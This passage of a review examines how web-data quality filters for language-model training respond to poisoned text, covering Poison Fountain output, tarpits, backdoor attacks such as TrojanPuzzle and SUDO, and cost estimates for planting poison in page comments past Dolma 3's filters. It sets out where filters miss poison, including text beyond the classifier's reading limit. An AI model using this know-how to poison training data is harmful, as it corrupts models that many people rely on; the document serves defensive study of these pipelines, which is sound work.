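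Scores from NVIDIA's classifiers rose even more than FineWeb-Edu's, although their teachers were not Llama models, so the preference is not peculiar to Llama. But all three classifiers were trained on the same sample of web pages and built on Arctic-Embed. Either could contribute to the bias, as could similar instructions to the teachers.

Research on search engines gives some idea of which surface features affect a large language model's ratings. In *Illusions of Relevance*, Tamber and Lin (2025) had GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1 8B rate from 0 to 3 how relevant a passage was to a query. When the researchers inserted the query or its keywords into unrelated passages, under 1% received the top rating. But when they added a random, unrelated sentence to relevant passages, GPT-4o still gave 53.2% of them the top rating, and Llama gave it to 22.6%. These results suggest that the models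 can recognise crude manipulation but may give more weight to a passage's overall impression than to its details. However, the study tested relevance to a query rather than educational value, and it did not vary a passage's style while keeping its content.

### Do classifiers favour text written by models?

Since Qwen wrote all the rewritten pages, the classifiers may have responded to typical language-model prose rather than to Wikipedia's style. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 24% of crawlable pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, compared with almost none before 2022. Their estimate is based on 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl and corrects for detection errors. If classifiers favour language-model prose, filtering will raise its share of the training data further, and an attacker who drafts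 poison with a chatbot will get a better score without trying to.

Some classifiers can be expected to score model-written text highly because models wrote many of their examples of good text. Half of DataComp-LM's reference set is synthetic, and a language model wrote 95% of the good examples for IBM's own classifier. *MiniCPM4* also lists model-written textbook material among its candidate examples of good text. Features that are common in such material and rare on the web increase the ratio *p*_HQ / *p*_LQ, and so the score. As models write more of the web, these features become less rare, so they should raise scores less in classifiers trained on recent crawls than in older ones. This explanation does not apply in the same way to the three classifiers in the rewriting study, which were trained on rated web pages.

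DataComp-LM's classifier also seems to favour human-written text that has the same format as its reference set. *Gaperon* mixed benchmark questions into a large web corpus and ranked everything by classifier score. DataComp-LM's classifier put every sample from two benchmarks, MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems), in the top 5%. Exam questions look rather like the instructions and answers it was trained to score highly.

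Comparisons between human-written and model-written text have produced mixed results. *It's All Training* (2026) presents SYNTH, a dataset of almost 80 billion tokens that language models wrote from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. Its developers used Propella-1, a model that annotates training data, to rate SYNTH and several web datasets, and SYNTH scored much higher on educational value. However, SYNTH covers subjects that Wikipedia's editors consider important, while a random web page may be an advertisement, so subject matter could explain some or all of the difference.

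In *One Model Is Not a Crowd*, Tripto, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared human and model-written comments on the same YouTube videos. The human comments dated from 2018 and 2019, before chatbots were in common use, and 35 language models wrote the others at similar lengths. The researchers joined the comments into documents of 256 to 512 tokens and ran these through a series of filters modelled on IBM's and NVIDIA's. A larger share of the human text passed than of most model-written sets. Only the most varied model-written set, for which several models each wrote about a different aspect of the video, did about as well. Classifier scores for educational value were similar for all the sets, and mostly low.

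All the scores in the YouTube experiment were low, so it is a weak test for a small preference for machine-written text. It is still evidence against a large one. The tea review gained more than two points when a model rewrote it as an encyclopedia entry, but when models imitated YouTube commenters, their text scored like comments.

The rise in FineWeb's scores since 2022 also fits the idea that classifiers give model-written text higher scores, but a change in which sites the crawler reached could have had the same effect, and *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* does not test any cause. No comparison described here varies the author while keeping subject and style fixed. So far, the results fit an effect of explanatory style better than an effect of machine authorship, though language models readily write in that style.

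### When a higher score is justified

Developers use the score to predict whether a page will be useful for training, and rewriting a page may actually make it more useful. *Recycling the Web* (2025) reports that models improved overall when trained on equal parts ordinary web text and synthetic text made by rewriting web documents. *It's All Training* reports larger differences between three 600-million-parameter models that were identical except for their training data. The model trained on SYNTH beat those trained on English Wikipedia and on a collection of educational PDFs by 16 to 17 percentage points on multiple-choice questions, and by 11 to 14 on open-ended ones. SYNTH includes worked reasoning and question-and-answer formats, so style is only part of its advantage.

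Some of the score increases in the rewriting study may therefore have been justified. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz did not train any models on the pages, so they cannot tell which increases were justified and which were errors. Some sensitivity to style may even be desirable for a developer who cares only about benchmark results. But it is a weakness for a developer worried about poisoned text, whether or not the increases were justified, because an attacker can copy the style without the honest content that usually comes with it.

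### Making the score less sensitive to style

A filter can combine several classifiers and keep only the pages that all of them accept. This helps less when the classifiers make the same mistakes. Suppose rewriting gets 6% of pages past one classifier and 7% past another. If the classifiers' mistakes were independent, about 0.4% of pages (0.06 × 0.07) would get past both. If every page that got past the first also got past the second, 6% would. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz do not report the overlap for their three classifiers, but it is probably large because the classifiers have so much in common.

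IBM's combination for GneissWeb is more varied, since its two fastText classifiers were trained on different reference sets. But both sets contain a lot of model-written text, so both classifiers may favour the same kind of prose. Emami Gohari and colleagues' benchmark gains do not show whether they do, because they measure the value of the selected text and not the classifiers' sensitivity to style.

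A developer could also train the classifier on pairs of pages that differ only in style. Let *s*(*x*) be the score of page *x*, *y* the teacher's rating, and *x*′ the same page in another style. Ordinary training reduces the squared error (*s*(*x*) − *y*)². Training on pairs would add a penalty for scoring the two versions differently:

(*s*(*x*) − *y*)² + λ(*s*(*x*) − *s*(*x*′))².

λ sets the weight of the penalty. The tea review's two scores differ by 2.24, which would add about 5λ to the total, so training would push them together. The pairs would have to match closely in content, which is difficult if the rewriter adds sentences of its own. A large λ would also stop the classifier from rewarding clearer writing, even when it makes better training text.

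Human labels could replace or at least correct the teacher's ratings. People cannot rate millions of pages, but a few comparisons may be enough. *CritiQ* (2025) describes a method in which language models work out quality criteria from only about 30 pairs of texts that people have compared. Models given further training on the text it selected did better in code, mathematics and logic than models trained on the unselected data. These results concern how useful the text is for training, and a method that infers criteria from so few pairs could easily mistake a stylistic habit for the reason people preferred a text.

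People have stylistic preferences too. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025), 19 annotators who compared human and model-written text in nine languages identified the source 87.6% of the time. They did not always prefer the human version, especially when they could not clearly tell which version was human. The students in the rewriting study were stricter than Llama, but nobody tested whether the encyclopedic versions impressed them less.

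The easiest remedy may be to change the teacher's instructions. The instructions in *TBDFiltering* (2026) weight linguistic quality at 40%, the value of the information at 40%, and safety and reliability, which includes factual soundness, at 20%. They also score gibberish and text that keyword stuffing has made unreadable as zero. This improves on a rubric that leaves out accuracy, but grammar and clarity still count for twice as much as reliability. A well-written page of plausible falsehoods could lose every point for reliability and still score up to 80%.

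Even that loss depends on whether the rater detects that something is wrong. Tamber and Lin gave GPT-4o more careful instructions for detecting passages with inserted material, and also trained separate classifiers for the task. Both often failed, particularly on topics and styles unlike those in the classifiers' training data.

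## Fluent text and code with false content

A classifier that ignores truth could still keep out most false text if false text usually read differently from true text. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) tested this on news, using a rebuilt version of GPT-3's classifier to score about 9,900 articles from outlets rated high for factual reliability and 7,700 from outlets rated low. The two sets of scores did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.085), and many articles from the unreliable outlets scored as high quality.

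Other properties affected the scores much more. Among opinion pieces from school newspapers, those about Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than those about food, and doubling a text's length added 9 points. The scores of 12,100 essays from an English exam correlated only weakly (0.12) with the examiners' marks and depended far more on which question the student had answered.

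The news result is now mostly of historical interest, because many developers have since moved from word counts to a larger model's ratings. It also tested truth only indirectly, since the reliability ratings applied to whole outlets, and an unreliable outlet can publish an accurate match report.

### Text and code with deliberate errors

In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang and colleagues ran a more direct test on the output of Poison Fountain, a service that started in December 2025. According to the technology news site Futurism, a source told The Register that the people behind it work for major US AI companies. Participating website owners forward crawlers' requests to the service, which generates a new text or program each time. Zhang and colleagues collected 2,000 responses in August 2026 and classified 968 as text and 1,003 as code. Most of the text looked like technical documentation.

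Three of the researchers read 322 of these documents and looked for four kinds of defect: a call to a nonexistent software function, misuse of a real one, a false factual claim, and broken logic. They found at least one defect in 219 documents (68.0%), with similar rates for text and code. One article describes a baseball game involving a nonexistent team, the Fort Worth Astros. Another document gives advice about a nonexistent version, 3.20, of the programming language Python. One program has two branches swapped, so it writes an empty value whenever it has a real one to write. The code is valid, and a reader would have to follow its logic to notice the mistake.

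The audit did not include any real documents for comparison. It confirmed that the service produces errors, but ordinary web pages and programs contain mistakes too, so we can't tell from the 68.0% figure how much worse the service's output is than the rest of a training set. The auditors found nothing wrong with nearly a third of the documents.

### What the fixed rules removed

Reddit users who discuss these tools disagree about whether filters would catch the output. Zhang and colleagues counted 11 threads in which users claimed it gets through and 16 in which users expected filters to remove it. To test this, they rebuilt four public curation pipelines. Three are the text pipelines for FineWeb, DataComp-LM, and C4, an older web dataset from Google. The fourth is the pipeline for StarCoder2, a language model for code.

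Only DataComp-LM's pipeline includes a quality classifier. The others use heuristic filters, deduplication and, for text, language identification, so their results are not evidence about quality classifiers. The table gives the survival rates for text.

| Documents | FineWeb | C4 | DataComp-LM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
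| Documents already in FineWeb | 84.8% | 79.6% | 1.2% |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

The poison survived FineWeb and C4 more often than unfiltered pages did. But these pipelines keep only English, and just 28.1% of the unfiltered pages were in English. Of the pages that passed language identification, FineWeb kept 33.2% and C4 kept 46.8%. Compared with these pages, the poison survived much less often under FineWeb and slightly more often under C4. Any estimate of how filtering changes the poison's share of a corpus therefore depends on the baseline.

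FineWeb's lower rate comes mostly from one rule and has little to do with the errors. The rule, which DeepMind devised for its Gopher language model, drops a document unless most of its words contain a letter. It accounted for 97.2% of the removals of Poison Fountain text. Documentation probably fails it because version numbers, brackets and other symbols count as words. The rule also removed real documentation from seven open-source projects, and FineWeb kept only 0.3% of that documentation. C4 does not use the rule and kept about half of both the real documentation and the poison.

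Poison in another format seems to do much better. Of 50 Poison Fountain texts that the researchers sampled, 41 had the form of documentation, and FineWeb kept just 1.6% of such texts. If the sample is typical, the other 18% must account for nearly all the survivors. Their survival rate *x* follows from

0.82 × 1.6% + 0.18 × *x* = 13.0%,

which gives about 65%. This is a rough figure, since only nine of the 50 texts were not documentation, but it is about twice the rate for ordinary English pages.

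The text that passed the filter was no more accurate than the rest. FineWeb kept 27 of the 158 texts that the auditors had read, and 23 of those (85%) were defective, compared with 69.6% before filtering. The sample is too small to show that filtering raised the rate.

DataComp-LM's pipeline kept only about one of the 968 poisoned texts, but it is very strict. It kept just 1.2% of the documents from FineWeb, all of which had already passed another developer's filters. It also applies the Gopher rules before the classifier, so most of the poisoned texts probably never reached it.

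For code, filtering made hardly any difference. StarCoder2's rules kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's programs, 95.0% of source files taken straight from GitHub, and 95.3% of files from The Stack, a published collection of source code. These rules remove near-copies, automatically generated files, markup, and files with overly long lines or too few letters and digits. Of the audited programs that passed, 65.2% were defective, compared with 66.5% before filtering. StarCoder2's training code comes from public repositories, not web pages, so the result applies only if someone uploads the poison to a site such as GitHub.

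### The classifiers on their own

Zhang and colleagues also scored the documents with two quality classifiers without first applying rule-based filters. FineWeb-Edu's classifier gave Poison Fountain's text an average of 1.21 and documents from FineWeb an average of 1.14. The deliberate errors therefore did not pull the average below that of ordinary web text. But the gap is small and both averages are far below the usual threshold of 3, so these scores don't show that much of the poisoned text would enter FineWeb-Edu.

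The gap was much larger with DataComp-LM's classifier, which scored 42.6% of the poison above its keep threshold, compared with 11.2% of real English pages from Common Crawl. Software documentation presumably shares more vocabulary with the instructions and explanations in this classifier's reference set than a typical web page does.

Real documentation would be a better comparison for judging whether errors lower the score. Zhang and colleagues ran real documentation through the full pipeline, but the rules removed nearly all of it, so its 0.2% survival rate doesn't show how the classifier would score it. The poison may therefore score highly because the classifier gives high scores to documentation in general. Even so, the classifier would admit a large share of the false text if the rules did not remove it first.

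A perplexity filter would not help either, because a language model could predict Poison Fountain's text more easily than real web text. The poison had a median perplexity of 31, compared with 42 for documents from FineWeb.

### Pages that make no sense

DataComp-LM's classifier did better against incoherent text than against false text. Zhang and colleagues tested it on the output of tarpits, programs that trap crawlers in endless generated pages. One tarpit, Nepenthes, uses a Markov generator, which picks each word based on what followed the same preceding words in a sample of real text. Its phrases look normal, but its sentences drift from the Red Sox to the Dutch to the population of Las Vegas. Nearly all Nepenthes pages passed the Gopher rules. Other rules then removed most of them from FineWeb and C4, while in DataComp-LM's pipeline the classifier removed most of them and only 2.0%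 survived.

DataComp-LM's classifier did best against a tarpit that a blogger had built. Of the tarpit's pages in Common Crawl, 69.1% survived FineWeb's pipeline and 63.6% survived C4's. The pages passed every heuristic filter, and only deduplication and the classifier rejected any of them. Zhang and colleagues then rebuilt the page format and filled it with their own Markov text. FineWeb's pipeline kept 91.9% of the rebuilt pages, while the classifier rejected all of them. FineWeb's result depended heavily on format. Removing the full stops at the ends of paragraphs made the text no less coherent, but it reduced survival to 16.4%.

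The classifier caught pages that the rules had missed, but perhaps not because they were incoherent. The rebuilt pages imitated 19th-century scientific prose, which has little in common with the classifier's reference set, and the researchers treat the rejection of every rebuilt page as specific to that text. Nepenthes pages passed the classifier about as often as ordinary English pages.

The classifier also scored 89.7% of the pages from another tarpit, Iocaine, above its threshold, although these pages contain only titles, metadata and links. Because fastText only averages word contributions, a list of words can score as highly as an article. In the full pipeline, language identification removed 93.9% of the Iocaine pages and the Gopher rules removed the rest. Rules and classifiers can therefore remove more nonsense together than either would alone, as long as they miss different pages.

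At least one page of nonsense has entered a published dataset. Zhang and colleagues searched the parts of FineWeb that came from two 2025 crawls, more than 443 million documents, and found one Nepenthes page. Common Crawl had stored 36 pages from the same maze in those crawls, and the rebuilt pipeline keeps 3.0% of such pages, so about one would be expected to survive. Poison Fountain started too late to appear in that dataset. From January to June 2026, Common Crawl stored 14 documents from the Poison Fountain feed. Ten were code, and all ten passed StarCoder2's rules.

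### Attacks with known effects

Zhang and colleagues did not train any models on the output they collected, so they do not know whether swapped branches or invented baseball teams would do any harm. They turned to three published attacks for evidence about poison that works. One inserts a rare trigger word into film reviews to mislead a program that classifies them. TrojanPuzzle makes a code-completion model suggest insecure code. SUDO poisons the examples of preferred answers that developers use to train a chatbot, so that a trigger makes it give unsafe answers.

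The researchers ran each poisoned document and its clean original through the same filters. The survival rates of the two versions differed by at most 6.4 percentage points in any pipeline, and in some cases the poisoned version survived more often. The trigger word in the film reviews made no difference to survival in the three text pipelines. It lowered survival, by 3.4 points, only when the researchers added a perplexity filter, which the published pipelines leave out.

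Individual filters sometimes favoured poisoned text by a larger margin. The Gopher rules alone accepted TrojanPuzzle's poisoned files at a rate 8.3 to 10.0 percentage points higher than the clean ones, because the insertions made short documents longer. FineWeb-Edu's classifier gave SUDO's poisoned answers an average score of 0.93, almost the same as the 0.95 for the refusals they replaced.

These attacks are an imperfect test of web filters. SUDO targets a later stage of training, whose data does not come from a web crawl. Film reviews and chatbot answers can also be very short. If a pipeline rejects nearly all of them for their length, the poisoned and clean versions will survive at similar rates whatever the poison contains. Still, the results suggest that the filters were not responding to the triggers themselves.

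### Checks on content

Some developers acknowledge that their filters do not check facts. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* warns that its pipeline may keep misinformation from the original crawl. The filter in *CuraWeb* drops any document that scores too low on writing, coherence, completeness or safety. It cut the pool from 34.2 billion documents to 23.2 billion, but its developers describe these criteria as measures of surface-level quality. The labels in *Gaperon* also take account of factual reliability and credible sources. However, the classifier learned only one overall quality label, so its F1 score of 75% does not show how well it recognises false text.

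Zhang and colleagues tested whether a program could detect poisoned code by looking up whether the libraries and functions in a file exist. The check flagged real code more often than the poison. It could not find the imports in 10.0% of files from The Stack, compared with 3.0% of Poison Fountain's, possibly because real files often refer to other parts of their own project. References to nonexistent names in Python's standard library were about equally common in both, at 3.8% and 3.4%.

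The researchers also built a table of known names from half of The Stack and checked the other half against it, which flagged 61.5% of genuine names as fabricated. A blocklist of known errors would also fail, because the service generates new errors each time. Every defect the auditors confirmed appeared only once in the 2,000 responses.

A language model can in principle follow a program's logic. Zhang and colleagues gave six models the auditors' instructions and compared the results with the auditors' labels. The best, Kimi-K2, agreed with the auditors on 80% of the documents. Since both flagged most documents, they would have agreed on about 53% by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

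(0.80 − 0.53) / (1 − 0.53) ≈ 0.57.

The worst model scored 0.16, while the auditors scored 0.92 among themselves on a similar measure. GPT-5.4-mini flagged 64.6% of the documents, close to the auditors' 68.0%, but it often flagged different ones. The models had the most trouble with errors that can be found only by reading the whole document. None of the six was among the strongest models of 2026, so better results may be possible.

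A checker no better than Kimi-K2 could still be useful. Its figures imply that it flagged about 79% of the defective documents and 18% of the sound ones. Removing everything it flagged would therefore discard some good text, but that loss is small for developers who already discard most of the web. However, these rates come only from Poison Fountain's output, and false alarms could be more frequent on real pages, especially in subjects where the model is weak.

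Cost may be a bigger obstacle. Zhang and colleagues do not estimate the cost of running such a model over a whole corpus, but another developer's experience suggests how much could be saved. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes how a language model's developers select what they call factual documents. A classifier with 8 billion parameters recognised valuable documents that a smaller one had rejected, but it was expensive to run on everything. The developers put cheaper filters in front of it, which kept about 95% of the relevant documents and cut the cost by more than a factor of ten. These classifiers look for documents with useful facts, which is a different task from checking whether the facts are true.

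Running a correctness check last could save money in a similar way. FineWeb-Edu's classifier keeps about 9% of FineWeb's text, so checking only that part would cost less than a tenth as much as checking it all. The expensive model would still have to process all of the remaining text, because cheap filters cannot flag fluent false text.

In a specialised field, a database of established facts can help detect false content. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) summarises a test of this in medicine, which Alber and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. They used a knowledge graph, a database that records how things such as drugs and diseases are related, to screen the answers of models trained on medical misinformation. The screening caught 91.9% of the harmful answers, and about four in five of the answers it flagged were harmful.

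Artsi and colleagues do not report what the screening cost. They also applied it to a model's answers rather than to training documents. An answer to a medical question makes a few claims about subjects that the medical knowledge graph covers, whereas a web page may make hundreds of claims about anything, including subjects outside the graph.

Developers can also check where a document came from. Zhang and colleagues point out that Reddit users had publicly named all three sites that the researchers traced from posts into Common Crawl, so a developer could have blocked those addresses without analysing any text. But that blocklist would have missed most of the tool output the researchers found in Common Crawl, because 88.5% of it (4,353 documents) came from two sites run by Iocaine's developer, which no post in their data had named.

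## Short insertions on pages that pass

Blocking known addresses does not stop false text in a comment on someone else's respectable page. A quality classifier may not help much either, because it scores the page as a whole, and a short comment is only a small part of it.

### One score for the whole page

For a fastText classifier, the effect of an insertion is easy to work out. Suppose a page has *N* words with an average contribution to the score of *m*, and someone adds *k* words with an average contribution of *q*. If we ignore n-grams, the new average is

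(*Nm* + *kq*) / (*N* + *k*) = *m* + (*k* / (*N* + *k*)) × (*q* − *m*).

The average moves from *m* towards *q* only in proportion to the insertion's share of the text. A 1,000-word page with an average of 1 scores 0.73. Adding 40 words of junk with an average of −3, which would score 0.05 alone, lowers the page's score only to 0.70. On a 100-word page with the same starting average, the same junk would lower the score to 0.46. A fluent comment changes the score less than junk does because its *q* is closer to *m*, and it may raise the score.

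Adding more criteria does not change the unit of decision. Each of the four scores in *CuraWeb* still covers an entire document.

Classifiers trained on a teacher model's ratings may also have learned to ignore insertions. Under the instructions that Penedo and colleagues gave their teacher model, a page earns the first point for basic educational information even if it includes advertisements and promotional material. The third point allows some extraneous information, and only the fourth requires that the page have little irrelevant content. With a threshold of 3, a good lesson with a promotional comment underneath could pass even if the teacher model detected the comment.

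### Text beyond the reading limit

Some classifiers process only the beginning of a long page. In *Documents in fineweb dataset may exceed max context length of this classifier*, a discussion on Hugging Face's website, a user asked how the company had handled such pages when it built FineWeb-Edu. The company replied that it cuts them off at the model's context length, the most text the model can process at once. NVIDIA's documentation page *nemo_curator.stages.text.classifiers.fineweb_edu* gives a default limit of 512 tokens for Hugging Face's classifier and for NVIDIA's two versions.

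The classifier reads roughly the first 380 words of English text. Anything later has no effect on the score, but it still enters the dataset if the page passes. Comments usually come below the article, so the classifier would normally not read those under an article of 400 words or more. Many pages are long enough for this to matter. Documents in a published sample of FineWeb average about 670 tokens (10 billion tokens in 15 million documents).

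Hugging Face's *FinePDFs* (2025) describes a later classifier, used on a dataset of PDF files, that covers more text. It scores the first 2,048 tokens of each document and, if the document has more than 10,000 characters, also scores the last 2,048. The higher score counts, so a bad ending can't lower the score of a document with a good beginning. The middle of a very long document isn't scored. PDF files rarely have comment sections, so this method would matter for comments only if a developer used it on web pages.

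### Comments inserted into crawled pages

Graf and colleagues estimated how often an inserted comment would end up in a training set, using a method called HalfLife to estimate each of the three factors in their formula for inclusion. To avoid harming real sites, they edited stored copies of pages rather than posting comments online. They used pages that Common Crawl had stored in December 2025 and replaced the existing comments with poison, in the form of questions and answers averaging 37.5 words in total. They also tested posting on a private copy of WordPress, the most common platform for comments, and found their test comment in the extracted text.

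The researchers scanned 181,857 pages and detected comments on 3.4% of them. They extracted the text with Resiliparse, which DataComp-LM also uses, and then applied the filters from Dolma 3, the dataset used to train the Olmo 3 models. Dolma 3's quality classifier is a fastText model that scores each page, with a separate threshold for each topic. The table shows the results of these steps for 190,000 crawled pages.

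| Step | Share that passes | Pages left out of 190,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 6,460 |
| The inserted text survives extraction | 71.9% | 4,645 |
| The page passes the heuristic filters | 28.8% | 1,338 |
| The page passes the language filter | 40.4% | 540 |
| The page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% | 255 |

The last three rates multiply to 5.5%, the chance that a page with extracted poison survives filtering. Over all five steps, the chance is

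0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013,

or 0.13%. The paper's introduction gives 0.15% instead, but the individual rates support the lower figure. Deduplication made no difference, presumably because the pages around the comments were all different.

An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the dataset would therefore need roughly 190,000 attempts (250 / 0.0013). This figure counts every crawled page as an attempt, including pages with nowhere to comment. An attacker who skipped those pages would need to post about 6,500 comments. The target of 250 comes from backdoor experiments and may not apply to comments that promote a belief.

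Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl's pages would be more documents than Wikipedia contributes to Dolma 3 (0.067%). This comparison assumes that someone poisons every page with a comment section, so it shows how many pages are exposed rather than the size of a likely attack.

The poison reduced survival only modestly. With their natural comments, 7.2% of the pages survived filtering, compared with 5.5% after poison replaced the comments. Graf and colleagues do not consider this effect significant, although about a quarter fewer pages survived. The filters may have responded to the poison's wording, or replacing longer discussions with a few dozen words may have left some pages too short. Most of the losses would have happened without any poison. In *Olmo 3*, about 15% of all documents remained after the heuristic and language filters, compared with 11.6% of the poisoned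 pages. This comparison is only approximate because the two samples cover different crawls.

### Advertisements

Advertising networks also let outsiders put text on other people's pages, but this text does not reach the training data. When Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 pages in Common Crawl, 92.9% were empty placeholders and none contained a text advertisement. A browser fills these slots by running a script after the page loads, but Common Crawl stores pages without running scripts.

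A crawler that runs the scripts that fill ad slots collects hardly any more text from advertisers. The researchers loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser, and about three quarters of the slots became separate embedded pages whose contents the browser hides from the page around them. Only 5.6% of the slots contained text in the page itself, all of it topic links generated by Google or stray pieces of code rather than text from an advertiser.

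This result applies only to advertisements that networks place automatically. Graf and colleagues excluded sponsored articles and other material that a site's owner approves, which can be part of the page's ordinary text. They considered such placements too difficult to arrange at scale.

### Assumptions behind the estimate

The calculation assumes that an attacker could post on all of the 3.4% of pages with detected comments. But an appendix to the paper lists 372,883 pages with comments, of which only 84,429 (22.6%) let people post without an account. If the attacker could use only those, the number of attempts would rise from 190,000 to about 820,000. The 22.6% is uncertain, because the appendix lists more pages with comments than the main analysis scanned in total, so the two counts must come from different samples. An attacker could also create accounts on some of the remaining sites.

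The estimate also leaves out moderation. Many sites hold comments for approval or run spam filters, and an owner may delete a comment before the crawler visits. If only one comment in ten were on the page when the crawler arrived, the attacker would need ten times as many attempts. The attacker also has to guess which pages the crawler will visit, whereas Graf and colleagues started from pages it had already stored.

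The quality threshold seems to have been very low. Graf and colleagues print the scores for only one example, a page with a comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia. The page scored 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1 and passed because the threshold for its topic was about 0.00001. Thresholds for other topics may be higher, but nearly half of the pages that reached the classifier passed it. If pages with comments passed at the 10% rate of DataComp-LM's filter instead of 47.1%, an attacker would need about 880,000 attempts. If the attacker were also limited to forms that require no account, they would need nearly 4 million.

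Other assumptions make the estimate too low for an attacker who chooses which pages to comment on. The language filter removed about 60% of the pages that reached it, presumably mostly because they were not in English, and an attacker could easily avoid those pages. An attacker who knows which pipeline the developer uses could also target the kinds of page it tends to keep.

These figures come from one pipeline, and Graf and colleagues warn that others may give different results. The choice of extractor alone could change the figures considerably. In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) ran the same crawled pages through three extractors and applied DataComp-LM's filters to each version. Of the pages that passed with at least one extractor, 61% passed with only one. Dolma 3, FineWeb and Nemotron-CC each use a different one of the three, so a comment on the same page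 could have quite different chances of getting into each dataset.

Li and colleagues suggest keeping every page that survives filtering with at least one extractor. Doing so increased the amount of text by up to 71% without hurting benchmark results. This is attractive to a developer who is running out of data, but it would probably also give an inserted comment more than one chance to get into the training data.

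### Scoring lines and passages

Scoring the parts of a page separately lets a classifier read all of a long page despite its reading limit. It also removes the advantage an insertion gets from the text around it, but only if the parts are short. A comment of 37.5 words is about 50 tokens, a tenth of a 512-token passage, so the surrounding text would still largely determine the score.

Henriksson, Tarkka and Ginter (2025), in *FinerWeb-10BT*, assessed text quality line by line. They had GPT-4o mini label 328,472 lines from 20,000 FineWeb documents as clean or as some kind of low-quality text, such as navigation menus, copyright notices or spam. It labeled about 86% of the lines clean. They trained a smaller classifier on these labels and used it to score every line in a 10-billion-token sample of FineWeb.

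Henriksson and colleagues removed 8% of the data when they cut lines that scored below 0.50, and 25% when they cut lines that scored below 0.90. With either threshold, models trained on the remaining data needed about a third less training to match the best score of a model trained on the full sample. But the models had only 124 million parameters, and the researchers used a single benchmark, HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose a sensible continuation of a text. Removing a quarter of the data could do more harm to a model's factual knowledge, which HellaSwag hardly tests.

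This classifier would probably miss a well-written false comment, because its developers were looking for noise. Their definition of high-quality text includes forum posts, and the highest-scoring lines they print are friendly, conversational sentences, such as a shopper's praise for a shirt, which scored 0.9655. A blatant advertisement might be classed as promotional content and spam, but a comment recommending one printer over another sounds much like the shopper's praise. The classifier also scores each line separately, so it can't detect that a remark about printers has nothing to do with the article above it.

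To use line scores against poison, a developer would have to decide what a bad line means for the rest of the page. Deleting only the line costs little if the classifier is wrong. Deleting the page is much more expensive, because errors add up. The labelled documents averaged about 16 lines. If the classifier wrongly rejected 1% of good lines, and its errors were independent, it would reject at least one line on

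1 − 0.99¹⁶ ≈ 15%

of good pages. Henriksson and colleagues add that filtering by line takes significantly more computing power than filtering by document.

*FLUX* describes line removal as a way to keep more data, since a page with a few bad lines can stay in the dataset without them. In its tests, a standard set of document filters cut a sample from 42.4 billion tokens to 23.4 billion. Adding a custom quality filter and line cleaning removed about another 10%, leaving 21.0 billion, and slightly improved benchmark results. The developers therefore prefer to remove lines instead of whole documents where possible. This could help an attacker, because a page that a document filter would have dropped may now stay, along with any fluent comments on it. The line rules in *Olmo 3* would not catch such comments either, because they look for lines with too many digits and for stock phrases such as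 "read more".

### Separating comments from the main text

Comments can be handled earlier, during extraction, because the original page often marks where they begin. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments before the rest of the page goes through the filters, or filtering them separately by quality or age. A separate quality filter would score a comment without the article around it, so a bad comment could no longer pass just because the article is good.

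Some text extractors can leave out comment sections. The documentation for Resiliparse's *HTML2Text* lists an option for whether to count comment sections as main content, and *With Python* describes a similar option in Trafilatura, the extractor that FineWeb uses. These options work only if the program recognises the comment section in the page's code, which it may fail to do on sites with unusual designs. They also don't remove poison in the article itself.

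None of these sources measures how much useful text developers would lose by removing comments. The loss would probably be small for article pages, since Graf and colleagues found comments on only 3.4% of the pages they scanned. Switching to an extractor that is stricter overall would also remove comments, but it would lose more useful text. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, DataComp-LM's pipeline produced 39 billion tokens with Resiliparse, 27 billion with Trafilatura and 25 billion with jusText, an extractor that favours full sentences. Scores on general language benchmarks were similar, but jusText usually deletes tables. When the researchers added pages with tables to the training data, a model trained on Resiliparse's versions scored 11.9% on questions about tables, while one trained on jusText's scored 1.6%.

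Graf and colleagues also propose comparing snapshots of the same page and treating user text added since the last crawl as riskier. A developer could then keep older comments and hold back new ones for a while, giving moderators time to delete poison. But this would also delay the use of recent discussion in training, and it would not help on sites that nobody moderates.

Removing all user comments would do the most damage on forums and question-and-answer sites, where they are the main content. DataComp-LM uses Reddit answers as examples of good text, and removing everything written by users would delete pages like these from the training data.

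## How filtering changes the weight of what it keeps

A filter that discards most of the web makes whatever it keeps a larger part of the training data. Suppose a filter removes 80% of the poisoned documents and 90% of everything else. Most of the poison is gone, but its share of the dataset has roughly doubled. The size of this effect depends on what fraction of each kind of text the filter keeps, and on how the developer uses a document's score to set the number of times it appears in training.

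### From score to weight

Filters usually keep only the documents that score above a threshold. This leaves the top 10% of documents in DataComp-LM's main dataset and about 9% of FineWeb's tokens in FineWeb-Edu. Developers may choose the threshold to keep enough training text rather than to enforce a standard of quality. Messmer, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection*, kept the top 10% of web documents in Chinese, German and French, but 56% in Arabic and 65% in Danish, because a stricter cut would have left too little text in those two languages.

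These cuts are measured in documents, but a model trains on tokens. *Gaperon* kept the 10% of English documents with the highest scores. These contained 651 billion of about 4.7 trillion tokens, or 14%, so they were about 1.4 times as long as the average document. A short poisoned page that passes such a filter therefore makes up a smaller share of the training tokens than of the documents.

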